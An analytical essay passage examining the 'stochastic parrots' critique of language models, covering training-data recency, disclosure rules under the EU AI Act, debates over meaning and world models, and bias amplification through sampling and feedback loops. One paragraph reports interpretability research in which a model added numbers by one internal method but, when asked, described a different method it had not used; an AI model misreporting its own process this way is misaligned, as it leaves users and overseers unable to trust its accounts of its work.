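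Retraining helps less than it might seem to, because new text is added to the old text instead of replacing it. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded a million of C4's pages. They estimated that 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and many of the rest were ten to twenty years old. The Archive sometimes records a page months late, and it had only about 65% of C4's pages. Most of the text was fairly recent when Google collected it, but any writing that reflected a change in attitudes during the final year would still have been mixed with a decade of earlier writing. The older phrasing stays more frequent for years, and so more probable in the model's output, unless the developer gives recent pages extra weight.

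Many assistants can now search the web while they answer, which addresses the worry about stale facts better than the worry about attitudes. A model with a search tool can find last week's court ruling, but the attitudes in its answer still depend on what it searches for, which pages the search engine returns and how the model summarises them. A blog that a crawler missed because few pages linked to it may well rank low in search results for the same reason. Part of the selection problem has moved from training to search, where it is harder to study because the results change from day to day.

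Bender and colleagues' definition of value lock also assumes that attitudes only become more inclusive, since it refers to preserving "older, less-inclusive understandings". If the public turned against a minority, a model trained on older text would preserve the more tolerant view, and frequent retraining would bring in the hostility. How often a company retrains a model therefore matters less than whether anyone examines the attitudes the model has picked up and can be asked to defend them.

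### Documentation debt

Examining a model's sources requires a record of them, and a developer in documentation debt has waited too long to make one. Two of the 2021 paper's authors had already helped design such records. In 2018 Gebru and others proposed datasheets, standard forms that state a dataset's purpose, collection method, contents and suitable uses. In the same year Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a similar form for language datasets. The 2021 paper builds on this work when it advises developers to collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

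The C4 audit tests whether a large dataset really is beyond documenting afterwards, since eight people documented a good deal of one with 365 million pages that somebody else had built. Sampling made this possible. If a share *p* of all pages has some property, the share in a random sample of *n* pages will typically be off by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the size of the whole dataset does not enter into it. For the 31% of discarded pages that were largely sexual, with a sample of 100,000, that gives an error of 0.15 percentage points, apart from any mistakes in sorting the pages. The estimate would be just as precise if Google had discarded 30 billion pages instead of 30 million.

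Sampling a dataset can miss rare material. If one page in 10 million contains a particular libel, a sample of 100,000 pages has a 99% chance of missing it, yet a dataset the size of C4 would include about 36 copies. Searching the full text works only if someone knows what to search for. Bender and colleagues make a related point about tests for bias in models, which usually start from the categories in American law, such as race and gender, and can overlook groups that matter elsewhere. Some questions on a datasheet can't be answered for web text, because nobody knows who wrote most of it.

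Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to inspecting training data than size, which makes inspection incomplete but not impossible. Dodge and colleagues could examine C4 because Google had published the scripts that build it, though running them costs thousands of dollars. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so nobody outside the company could do the same for that model.

### What developers now disclose

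Most developers still disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to meet. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they once made public. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

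Twenty of the indicators concern data, including the five largest sources of each type, the mix of languages and subjects, how the data was filtered, and whether any outsider has access to it. None covers whose dialects or opinions the text represents, which is the central question of the selection argument, so a company could earn full marks on data without answering it.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to cover older ones. The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training, and follows a form that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline".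 Those who don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission expects the summaries of training data to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. These aims are close to the concerns of Bender and colleagues, but the form is poorly suited to them. Developers must list the top 10% of the sites they scraped, ranked by amount of text, but they need not give the proportions of their sources, and they report the amount of text only within one of three very broad ranges. The section on processing deals with copyright and the removal of illegal content, so developers could leave out a block list like C4's, which mostly removed legal text. They also need not report text that a model retrieves while answering, although the Commission accepts that this text may significantly influence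 the output.

Compliance began slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, with only a very brief description of its training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft had answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

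The large companies began to publish their summaries as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, five days after the EU's AI Office gained the power to impose penalties, researchers had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, though the form requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so nobody could look up what that edition contained. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

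The AI Accountability Lab has since raised its count to 80 summaries, with 46 models lacking one. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The lab marks optional questions as if they were compulsory, so a low grade does not necessarily mean a company has broken the law. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland with up to 70 billion parameters, received an A and an A+.

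Judging by Apertus, a developer that tries to document its sources can do so reasonably well, even for a fairly large model. The biggest companies have the money to do this, but they also have reasons to disclose as little as they can, including competition and copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. California has a law on training data disclosure, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

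Better compliance would still leave some information hidden. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws reveal what is in a dataset but not the practices, standards and reasons that produced it. For example, a list of C4's largest sources, which include Google's patent site, Wikipedia and major newspapers, looks harmless. The damage to African American English came from a processing step, and researchers discovered the damage only because they could rebuild the dataset without that step.

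### Choosing text instead of filtering it

Bender and colleagues prefer curation as a remedy. Developers would choose what to include instead of gathering everything and then trying to remove the worst of it. They would look for communities that the web underrepresents, much as some educators have turned to oral histories because the written record favours colonial views.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of sources matters. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4, also favored Jewish people over Arab people when it had to choose, for example, whether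 an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused this preference, and they thought it would be very hard to control many kinds of bias at once just by picking websites.

Cost is the more practical objection to curation. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) notes Bender and colleagues' concerns but concludes that keeping a large multilingual collection of web text up to date by hand is still "a very expensive, time-consuming task". The communities that curation is supposed to help often have the least text available, and developers often have the fewest employees who can find it. Curators also have their own viewpoints, though one can at least ask them to explain their choices.

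Developers now choose much of their training data, for reasons that have little to do with diversity. Besides crawling the web, they license text from publishers and online platforms, pay people to write examples, reuse conversations with their own customers, and generate text with other models, as Wan and colleagues describe. Each of these additional sources favours some people over others. A large publisher can negotiate a licence more easily than a blogger can, customer conversations come only from customers, and generated text may carry over the views of the model that wrote it. The four stages described in 2021 don't cover these sources, and developers disclose so little about them that outsiders can't yet measure them as Dodge and colleagues measured C4.

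## What "stochastic parrot" means and whether it fits current models

Better-chosen training text might lead a language model to produce fairer opinions, but Bender and colleagues think the model would still not understand the text. They define a language model as software that writes by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" during training. It relies on "probabilistic information about how they combine", they write, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

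Most of these terms are technical. A linguistic form is a written or spoken word or sentence, apart from what the writer or speaker means by it. The probabilistic information is the next-word probabilities that training produces. "Haphazardly" is less apt, because picking a word at random from good probabilities is not careless. *In defense of stochastic parrots* compares this to poker, where nobody can predict a single hand but many deals follow known odds.

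"Stitching together" observed sequences describes older n-gram models better than it describes GPT-3. An n-gram model counts how often each word followed the previous few words in its training text and turns the counts into probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-word sequences. Any collection of text lacks nearly all of them, and when a sequence is missing, the model has to use counts of shorter ones. A neural network calculates its probabilities from its parameters instead, so it can give a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has ever written. Bender and colleagues recognize the difference and contrast n-gram models, which usually look at five words or fewer, with newer models whose text seems coherent over several paragraphs. Their definition therefore doesn't mean that GPT-3 is a table of word counts, though the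 wording suggests it.

The important words in the definition are "without any reference to meaning". Just before it, Bender and colleagues say that a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or any model of the reader's state of mind. They argue that this is because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share thoughts. Readers supply the coherence themselves. They picture the author as they read, even when the author is a stranger, and they do so just as readily when there is no author.

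Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, notes that one could easily object that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener. He answers that the text preserves the form of their communication but not the intent behind it, a distinction that comes from an earlier paper.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender wrote that paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper followed a long 2018 Twitter argument over whether a system can learn meaning from text alone, and it won an award at a computational linguistics conference.

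Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker might want to get across, then meaning is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

"It's cold in here", for example, belongs in at least two pairs, one with a remark about the temperature and one with a request to close the window. Understanding an utterance means working out which intent the speaker had. The argument then runs as follows:

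1. Meaning links expressions to intents, and intents concern things outside language, such as the window.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions, which are form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.
4. So a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that this data reflects what speakers intended.

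They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate desert islands. They message each other using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen either island, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, O can predict quite accurately how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

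This works for small talk. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how well it works. O can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But O has seen B respond to other inventions, and can send something like "Cool idea, great job!", which A takes for a real reply. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no useful answer, and A would now discover the deception unless the bear killed A first.

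The catapult episode is meant to show that A does all the work of making sense of O's reply, a point that reappears in the 2021 paper. The bear episode is closer to a prediction that a system trained on form will fail when someone needs help with an unfamiliar problem. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got useless answers. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". From the results, they concluded that the task was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM".

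GPT-3, announced the same year, proved that prediction wrong. It was a pure language model, yet in OpenAI's tests it added two-digit numbers without a mistake after seeing some worked examples. Bender and Koller could answer that it did the sums by manipulating form. But if form is enough for arithmetic, we cannot infer from their premises what a system trained on form will be unable to do.

### Whether text can stand in for the world

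The third premise is weaker than it looks, because one side of a relation can reveal a lot about the other. Someone who has never seen a map of France can draw one of fifty towns from a table of the distances between them, though the map may be rotated or mirrored. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed place names into Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and found that a simple linear formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the activity inside the network. The models had learned from text, which contains many phrases like "an hour north of Lyon".

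Structure of this kind still doesn't connect a name to a place. The octopus might work out from enough messages that coconuts grow on palms and are hard to open, but still be unable to pick one out of a pile of objects. How much this matters depends on the task. Giving advice about a bear mostly requires knowing how bears, sticks, distance and noise are related, and people have written this down. Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly. The octopus had only two islanders' chat to learn from, whereas a model trained on the web has processed many pages about bears.

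Bender and Koller anticipated the argument that more text would be enough. They replied that speakers keep producing new sentences about new situations, so no collection of text can cover them all. This is a fair reply, but it changes the question from what is possible in principle to how well models handle new situations, which experiments can answer.

A different objection is that a speaker's words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words might refer in the same way, since its training text has a history that leads back to the things people were writing about. Pete Wolfendale, a philosopher quoted in *LLMs are "in the game,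 even if they're not strictly playing it"*, also thinks Bender is wrong to dismiss what the models produce. He groups her with the followers of John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a man could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language.

Bender could reply that Putnam at least meant to talk about elms, while a model doesn't mean to talk about anything. The disagreement is then about the first premise. *polly wants a better argument* points out that Bender and Koller's argument depends on defining meaning as a relation to communicative intents. If only a being with intents can mean something, and a model has none, then it means nothing by definition, however well it performs. People can use the word "meaning" that way, but the definition then gives no reason to expect poor performance.

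### What post-training adds

The second premise was true of GPT-3 but is not true of most current assistants. Many learn from images as well as text, and all go through post-training. Kelsey Piper emphasizes this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), where she calls the idea that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation".

Piper installed GPT-2, a base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued her sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned "under fire" and won election to Congress in 1887. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it again continued the text instead of answering, this time with a passage about a Mrs Taylor and her letters. A post-trained assistant replied in verse that the president was Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper concludes that almost all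 the intelligent behaviour of current systems comes from the work done after the first stage of training.

This goes too far, because her comparison changes both the model's size and whether it has had post-training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as Piper partly acknowledges. A large base model often answers such a question correctly if the prompt is laid out like a quiz, with a few questions and answers first. One reader commented that every language model in use is still a next-token predictor (a token is a word or part of a word), that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions, and that nearly all the information is already in the base model. The comment is right about the mechanism, since the software still calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one after post-training.

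But after post-training, the probabilities no longer estimate the same thing. The first stage of training rewards a model for imitating real text. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model writes whole answers, people or software score them, and training raises the average score.

An answer that nobody would have written on the web can get the highest score. "Likely" now means likely to score well, which the 2021 definition doesn't cover because it refers to sequences "observed" in training data.

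The basis for the scores matters to Bender and Koller's argument. In another of their examples, a system learns from all the Java programs on the software site GitHub but never sees one run. They argue that it could not learn what the programs do. Developers now routinely have models write programs, run them, and reward the ones that pass their tests. This gives the models information about what programs do, which the system in the example lacked. Human ratings likewise give models some information about what readers want. Salvaggio admits that, of the three denials, he finds it hardest to accept that these systems have no model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry now tunes them to an imagined reader.

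None of this gives a model an intention to communicate. Salvaggio also points out that a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left still receives the answer as text. But the timetable changes when the trains do, so this text carries up-to-date information about something outside language. That information seems to be all the octopus would have needed to give A the right departure time.

### Models of a domain inside the network

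"Any model of the world" is the part of the 2021 text that researchers can test most directly, because they can look inside a network for one. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on millions of sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, each written as a list of squares. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. After training, 0.01% of the moves it proposed were illegal, compared with 93% before training.

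Memorization could not explain this, because the network still proposed legal moves nearly every time in another run, where the researchers had left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. They then trained a second, simpler network to read the state of each square from the first one's internal activity, and it was wrong for only 1.7% of squares. To test whether the first network used this information, they altered its activity to represent one disc as flipped, and its proposed moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. A network trained only to predict sequences of moves had built a model of the game that produced them and used it to make its predictions.

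Othello is a very small world, and a list of moves determines the position completely. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a less favourable result with a real city in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Their network learned from turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. It gave valid routes for ordinary journeys almost every time, but its model of Manhattan was poor. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist, and closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

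*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides some of the best evidence from language models in use. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responded to a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, which the prompt does not mention, before the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts instead of repeating a stored sentence.

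Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. This gives some support to each side, because the model worked out the sum but more or less parroted the explanation. The researchers also report that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other parts of the network may not work as neatly.

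### Tests with invented languages

Researchers can try to separate meaning from surface patterns by looking inside a network, or by setting a task where the patterns in ordinary text lead to the wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples of correct output, and asked the models to use them.

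One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English to test whether models simply echo what is in the prompt. The researchers asked each model for an ordinary story, for an ordinary story after showing it a list of rare pairs, and for a story in a language built from those pairs. If models simply echo the prompt, the last two requests should produce about the same number of rare pairs. The researchers ran each request 50 times per model, and the table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

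| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list shown | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning switched on | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama, a base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three models used the letters when instructed to and rarely otherwise, though seeing the list alone had a small effect. (The Llama figures include any text around the story, which the researchers removed for the other models.) In a second experiment, models had to add an extra verb to each sentence, either related or irrelevant to the main verb, and all of them produced such pairs. In a third, they translated sentences into a language whose words shared no characters with the prompt, and some answers were exactly right. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their tasks and found only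 one, in unrelated contexts.

The results for Llama, a base model, are too weak to support Zimmerman and colleagues' conclusion that surface patterns cannot explain this behaviour "even for base-model LLMs". Llama's use of the rare letters was not reliably higher when it had to write in the language than when it had merely seen the list. Every model beat a random string of characters on the easier translation task, but that is a weak test. The evidence against the parrot description is therefore weakest for the kind of model that Bender and colleagues were describing, though Llama may have failed only because a base model doesn't treat an instruction as something to follow.

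The claim that Zimmerman and colleagues test also differs from Bender and Koller's. They set out to refute the view that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns explain everything a model produces, and they succeed for the stronger models. They don't claim to have found understanding equivalent to a person's, and their experiments could not detect communicative intent even if a model had it.

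### What the models of 2026 can do

Current models do things that neither paper gave readers reason to expect. Piper describes asking Claude to change the code of a video game. When the game crashed, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the image, read the message and fixed the fault while she got on with her work.

Models have also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed an example, found with the AI model Fable, that shows this conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. He noted that anyone can check the example very quickly but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In September, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes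 problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce it.

"Haphazardly stitching together" observed sequences does not explain these results on any sensible reading of the phrase. The answers could not have been in the training data because nobody had written them down. The results also rule out the idea that these systems can only produce variations on familiar text.

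These proofs are less decisive about meaning. Mathematics is the field where the most can be done by manipulating form alone. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof about fluids by comparing symbols with rules, without any grasp of what a fluid is. Someone who holds that meaning requires contact with physical things, or an intention to tell somebody something, can therefore accept every one of these proofs and keep that view. Bender and Koller cannot easily make this defence, because they used arithmetic as their example of a world outside language and treated a failure at "three plus five" as evidence that a model had no access to it. By that reasoning, solving famous problems should count as evidence that a model does grasp meaning.

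### A description that can be wrong

In May 2026, Bender answered her critics by writing that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview article by Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), calls it a metaphor, which is compatible with her answer because metaphors can describe. In *On Flocks* (2026), Salvaggio similarly calls the phrase a technical description meant to help people judge what they can infer from a model's output, not an indictment of what the system could do.

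She is right that two words aren't an argument, but they are a description that can be false, and the 2021 paper argues for it. Bender and colleagues give what the training data lacked as the reason a model's text cannot have had any grounding. They also say that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on certain tests, and that careful changes to the test data can show this.

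Bender and colleagues cited real evidence for this description. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, nearly matching untrained people, by exploiting words such as "not" that happened to appear more often in correct answers. When they added a mirror image of each question so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. If this experiment can support the description, experiments with the opposite result can count against it. The experiment also shows only how one model did well on one test, whereas Bender and colleagues drew a conclusion about language models in general.

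The denial of "any model of the world" is the weakest part of the definition. It could be defended by taking "the world" to mean the physical world encountered directly. Salvaggio reads it in roughly this way, and holds that a model has a picture of how people talk, not of the state of the world. But a model learned indirectly can still be a model of the world, just as a street map copied from other maps is still a map of the streets. A network that uses an internal Othello board, or the fact that Dallas is in Texas, has a model of something besides word order. The word "any" is a poor fit even for GPT-2, which preceded the paper, although the best evidence came later.

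Mitchell has moved further than Bender. In a 2026 piece, she still applies the phrase to language models but says it does not apply to AI systems as a whole. The distinction is useful because a system that searches the web, runs programs and checks the results has sources of information that its language model lacks. But a post-trained model does not fit neatly into either category.

### Seven claims under one name

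Much of the disagreement persists because people use "stochastic parrot" for at least seven different claims, and evidence could settle only some of them.

| What "stochastic parrot" may mean | Can a test settle it? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model only reproduces word patterns at the frequencies in its training text | Yes | False |
| What happens inside it is not reasoning | Only if someone specifies which process counts | Researchers have traced some multi-step processes, but not most |
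| Its skill is superficial and collapses on unfamiliar problems | Yes | False as a general rule, though some models do fail this way |
| It cannot change its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | Yes, given a definition of belief | It can use new information within a conversation; lasting change needs stored notes or more training |
| It takes no part in the human practice of giving reasons and answering for them | No, since it depends on what people require of a participant | Better performance makes no difference |
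| It has no goals | Partly | Agents pursue tasks over many steps; whether the goals are their own is in dispute |
| It lacks consciousness, or something else that only living minds have | No accepted test exists | Better performance makes no difference |

Bender and Koller's claim that a model's words connect to nothing outside language might well count as an eighth. The 2021 paper combines parts of several. It questions the process inside the model, treats high scores as superficial, and holds that communication needs someone who has intentions and is accountable.

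The claims call for different responses. Someone who thinks that models break down on unfamiliar problems should want harder tests, and should change their mind if models pass them. Someone who thinks that a model cannot be held accountable for its output should want laws that hold a company accountable instead, and has no reason to change their mind when a model produces a proof. The two appear to agree when both call language models stochastic parrots. Because the phrase covers both claims, a person who has lost the argument about ability can switch to the one about accountability, often without noticing. Opponents make the reverse mistake when they treat a solved problem as evidence that someone is now accountable for the output.

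### Which of the harms need the claim

Most of the harms that Bender and colleagues describe do not depend on whether models understand anything. Bias absorbed from training text is the clearest case. People pick up prejudices from what they read even though they understand it, so a model that understood text perfectly might do the same. If biased word associations affect how a system sorts job applications, applicants are harmed whether or not the system understands the text. Bender and colleagues also note that the risk of a model revealing personal details from its training data doesn't depend on its text seeming coherent.

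Misplaced trust looks more closely tied to the claim, since the paper attributes it to readers finding meaning where there is none. But the harm requires only that a reader relies on a false statement and that nobody is accountable for it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes close to conceding this in a footnote. It gives accountability for the truth of the output, whether held by the system or the organisation using it, as one clear way to tell real communicative intent from software that merely steers a model's output. People can check for accountability by looking at institutions, without examining the network's internals. How often trust is misplaced depends on the error rate, which has fallen for many tasks, though readers may also check less as it falls.

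The argument about research does depend on the claim that language models manipulate form without understanding it. Bender and colleagues asked whether work on ever larger models had taught anyone how to build machines that understand language, or whether the field had "been led down the garden path". The effort was misdirected if a model can pass every test by manipulating form and still be no closer to understanding. But form and feedback together seem to have produced internal models of the world, at least in part. If so, building larger models was one of the more productive directions the field could have taken, and the case for smaller models has to rest on cost, documentation and bias.

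The claim that language models understand nothing is misleading about some harms, because those harms grow as the models get better. The paper's example is extremists using GPT-3 to fill a message board with convincing recruits, which works better with a more capable model. *polly wants a better argument* cites the Chinese government's reported use of language models for minority languages to extend its surveillance of the people who speak them. Telling those people that the software understands nothing would not comfort them, and it could weaken the case for stopping its use. Salvaggio, from the other side of the debate, reaches a similar conclusion in *On Flocks*, arguing that serious criticism of language models never required them to be useless, so critics don't need to insist that the models don't work.

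## How models reproduce and amplify bias in their training text

Bender and colleagues expect language models to "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". A model reproduces a bias if its output is as biased as its training text, and amplifies it if the output is more biased. Amplification makes an already common prejudice more common instead of just passing it on, and the effect can compound if later models learn from the output.

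### How a 70% tendency becomes 100%

Suppose that in some training text "he" follows "the doctor said that" 70% of the time and "she" 30%, and that a model has learned exactly these probabilities. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out every other word that could come next.) If the software picks words at random according to the probabilities, about 70 of every 100 stories it writes with that phrase will have a male doctor, which reproduces the bias in the text. If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will, which amplifies the bias. The model is the same in both cases, so the amplification comes entirely from how the software picks words.

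Many programs use a setting in between, called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

Developers lower the temperature to get more predictable text, and the share of male doctors rises from 70% to 84% as a side effect.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a program to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the program's labels for new pictures. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Across 212 activities the gender imbalance grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7 points where it was already strong, though fewer than half of the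 activities showed any amplification.

The cause is probably much the same as in the doctor example. The program chooses the most probable combination of labels, so when a picture is unclear it chooses whatever was most common in training. Zhao and colleagues then required the share of men for each activity to stay within 5 percentage points of its share in the training pictures, as far as possible. This cut the average amplification by about 40% and lowered accuracy only from 24.1% to 24.0%, so the amplification was adding almost nothing to accuracy. But the program was wrong about three times out of four, so it had to guess often, and a more accurate one might rely less on stereotypes.

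### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Bender and colleagues support their claim about language models by citing *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the web, split each in half, and had five base models continue the first halves. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The researchers scored these with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, and counted a continuation as toxic if its score was at least 0.5.

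GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 50% of non-toxic prompts. The figure was 60% for GPT-1, which was trained on books, and 44% for a model called CTRL when it was set to write like Wikipedia. However, Gehman and colleagues had deliberately chosen half of their source sentences for being toxic, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts were the non-toxic half of a toxic sentence.

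The study shows that toxic output doesn't require a toxic request. It doesn't show amplification, which would require comparing the output with the training text. The published figures allow a rough comparison. If each text has a probability *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, it had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, which means that about 1.6% of individual texts were toxic. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a document has more room for an insult than a text of about 15 words, but they don't suggest that GPT-2 was more toxic than its training text. The evidence that Bender and colleagues cite supports the claim that models reproduce bias, but doesn't settle whether they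 amplify it.

### The feedback loop

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a loop:

1. A model learns biases from web text.
2. People publish text that the model has written.
3. Some readers pick up the biases or have their existing ones reinforced, and treat other people worse as a result.
4. Developers collect the published text and train new models on it.

There is experimental evidence that models reproduce toxicity in their training text. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 further training on about 150,000 web documents. The share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text rose from 48% to 77% when the documents were toxic and fell to 23% when they were not. Since the starting model was the same, the difference must come from the documents.

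Models can also develop biases that don't come from their training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly assign jobs to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models came to favour some groups for some jobs because they settled too quickly on whatever had worked in the first few rounds, a problem that cleaner training data would not prevent.

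The most relevant experiment on how readers are affected is by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was slanted. The survey came right after the task, so it did not measure whether the effect lasted, and an opinion about social media may be easier to shift than a prejudice about a group of people.

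Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested more of the feedback loop between people and AI in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The sets were balanced, but people answered "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified the sets as sad about 65% of the time, and new participants who saw its answers became more likely to answer "sad" themselves. In another experiment, people looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men. Afterwards they were more likely to pick a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. The second experiment involved a real stereotype, but neither used a language model.

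Amplification could compound at the last step. In the doctor example, suppose that each new model learns the proportions in its training text exactly, and that its output then becomes training text for the next model. The table gives the share of "he" in the text each model learns from.

| Model | Random picking, only synthetic text | Temperature 0.5, only synthetic text | Temperature 0.5, half original text |
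|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 84% | 77% |
| Third | 70% | 97% | 81% |
| Fourth | 70% | 99.9% | 82% |

Random sampling leaves the bias unchanged on average. At the lower temperature, women soon disappear from the generated text unless the developer keeps training on the original text, in which case the share of "he" levels off at about 83%.

In experiments for *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto repeatedly retrained models on data that included the models' own output. Bias grew in tasks such as labelling photographs and generating text, but it grew less when the output resembled random samples from the training data.

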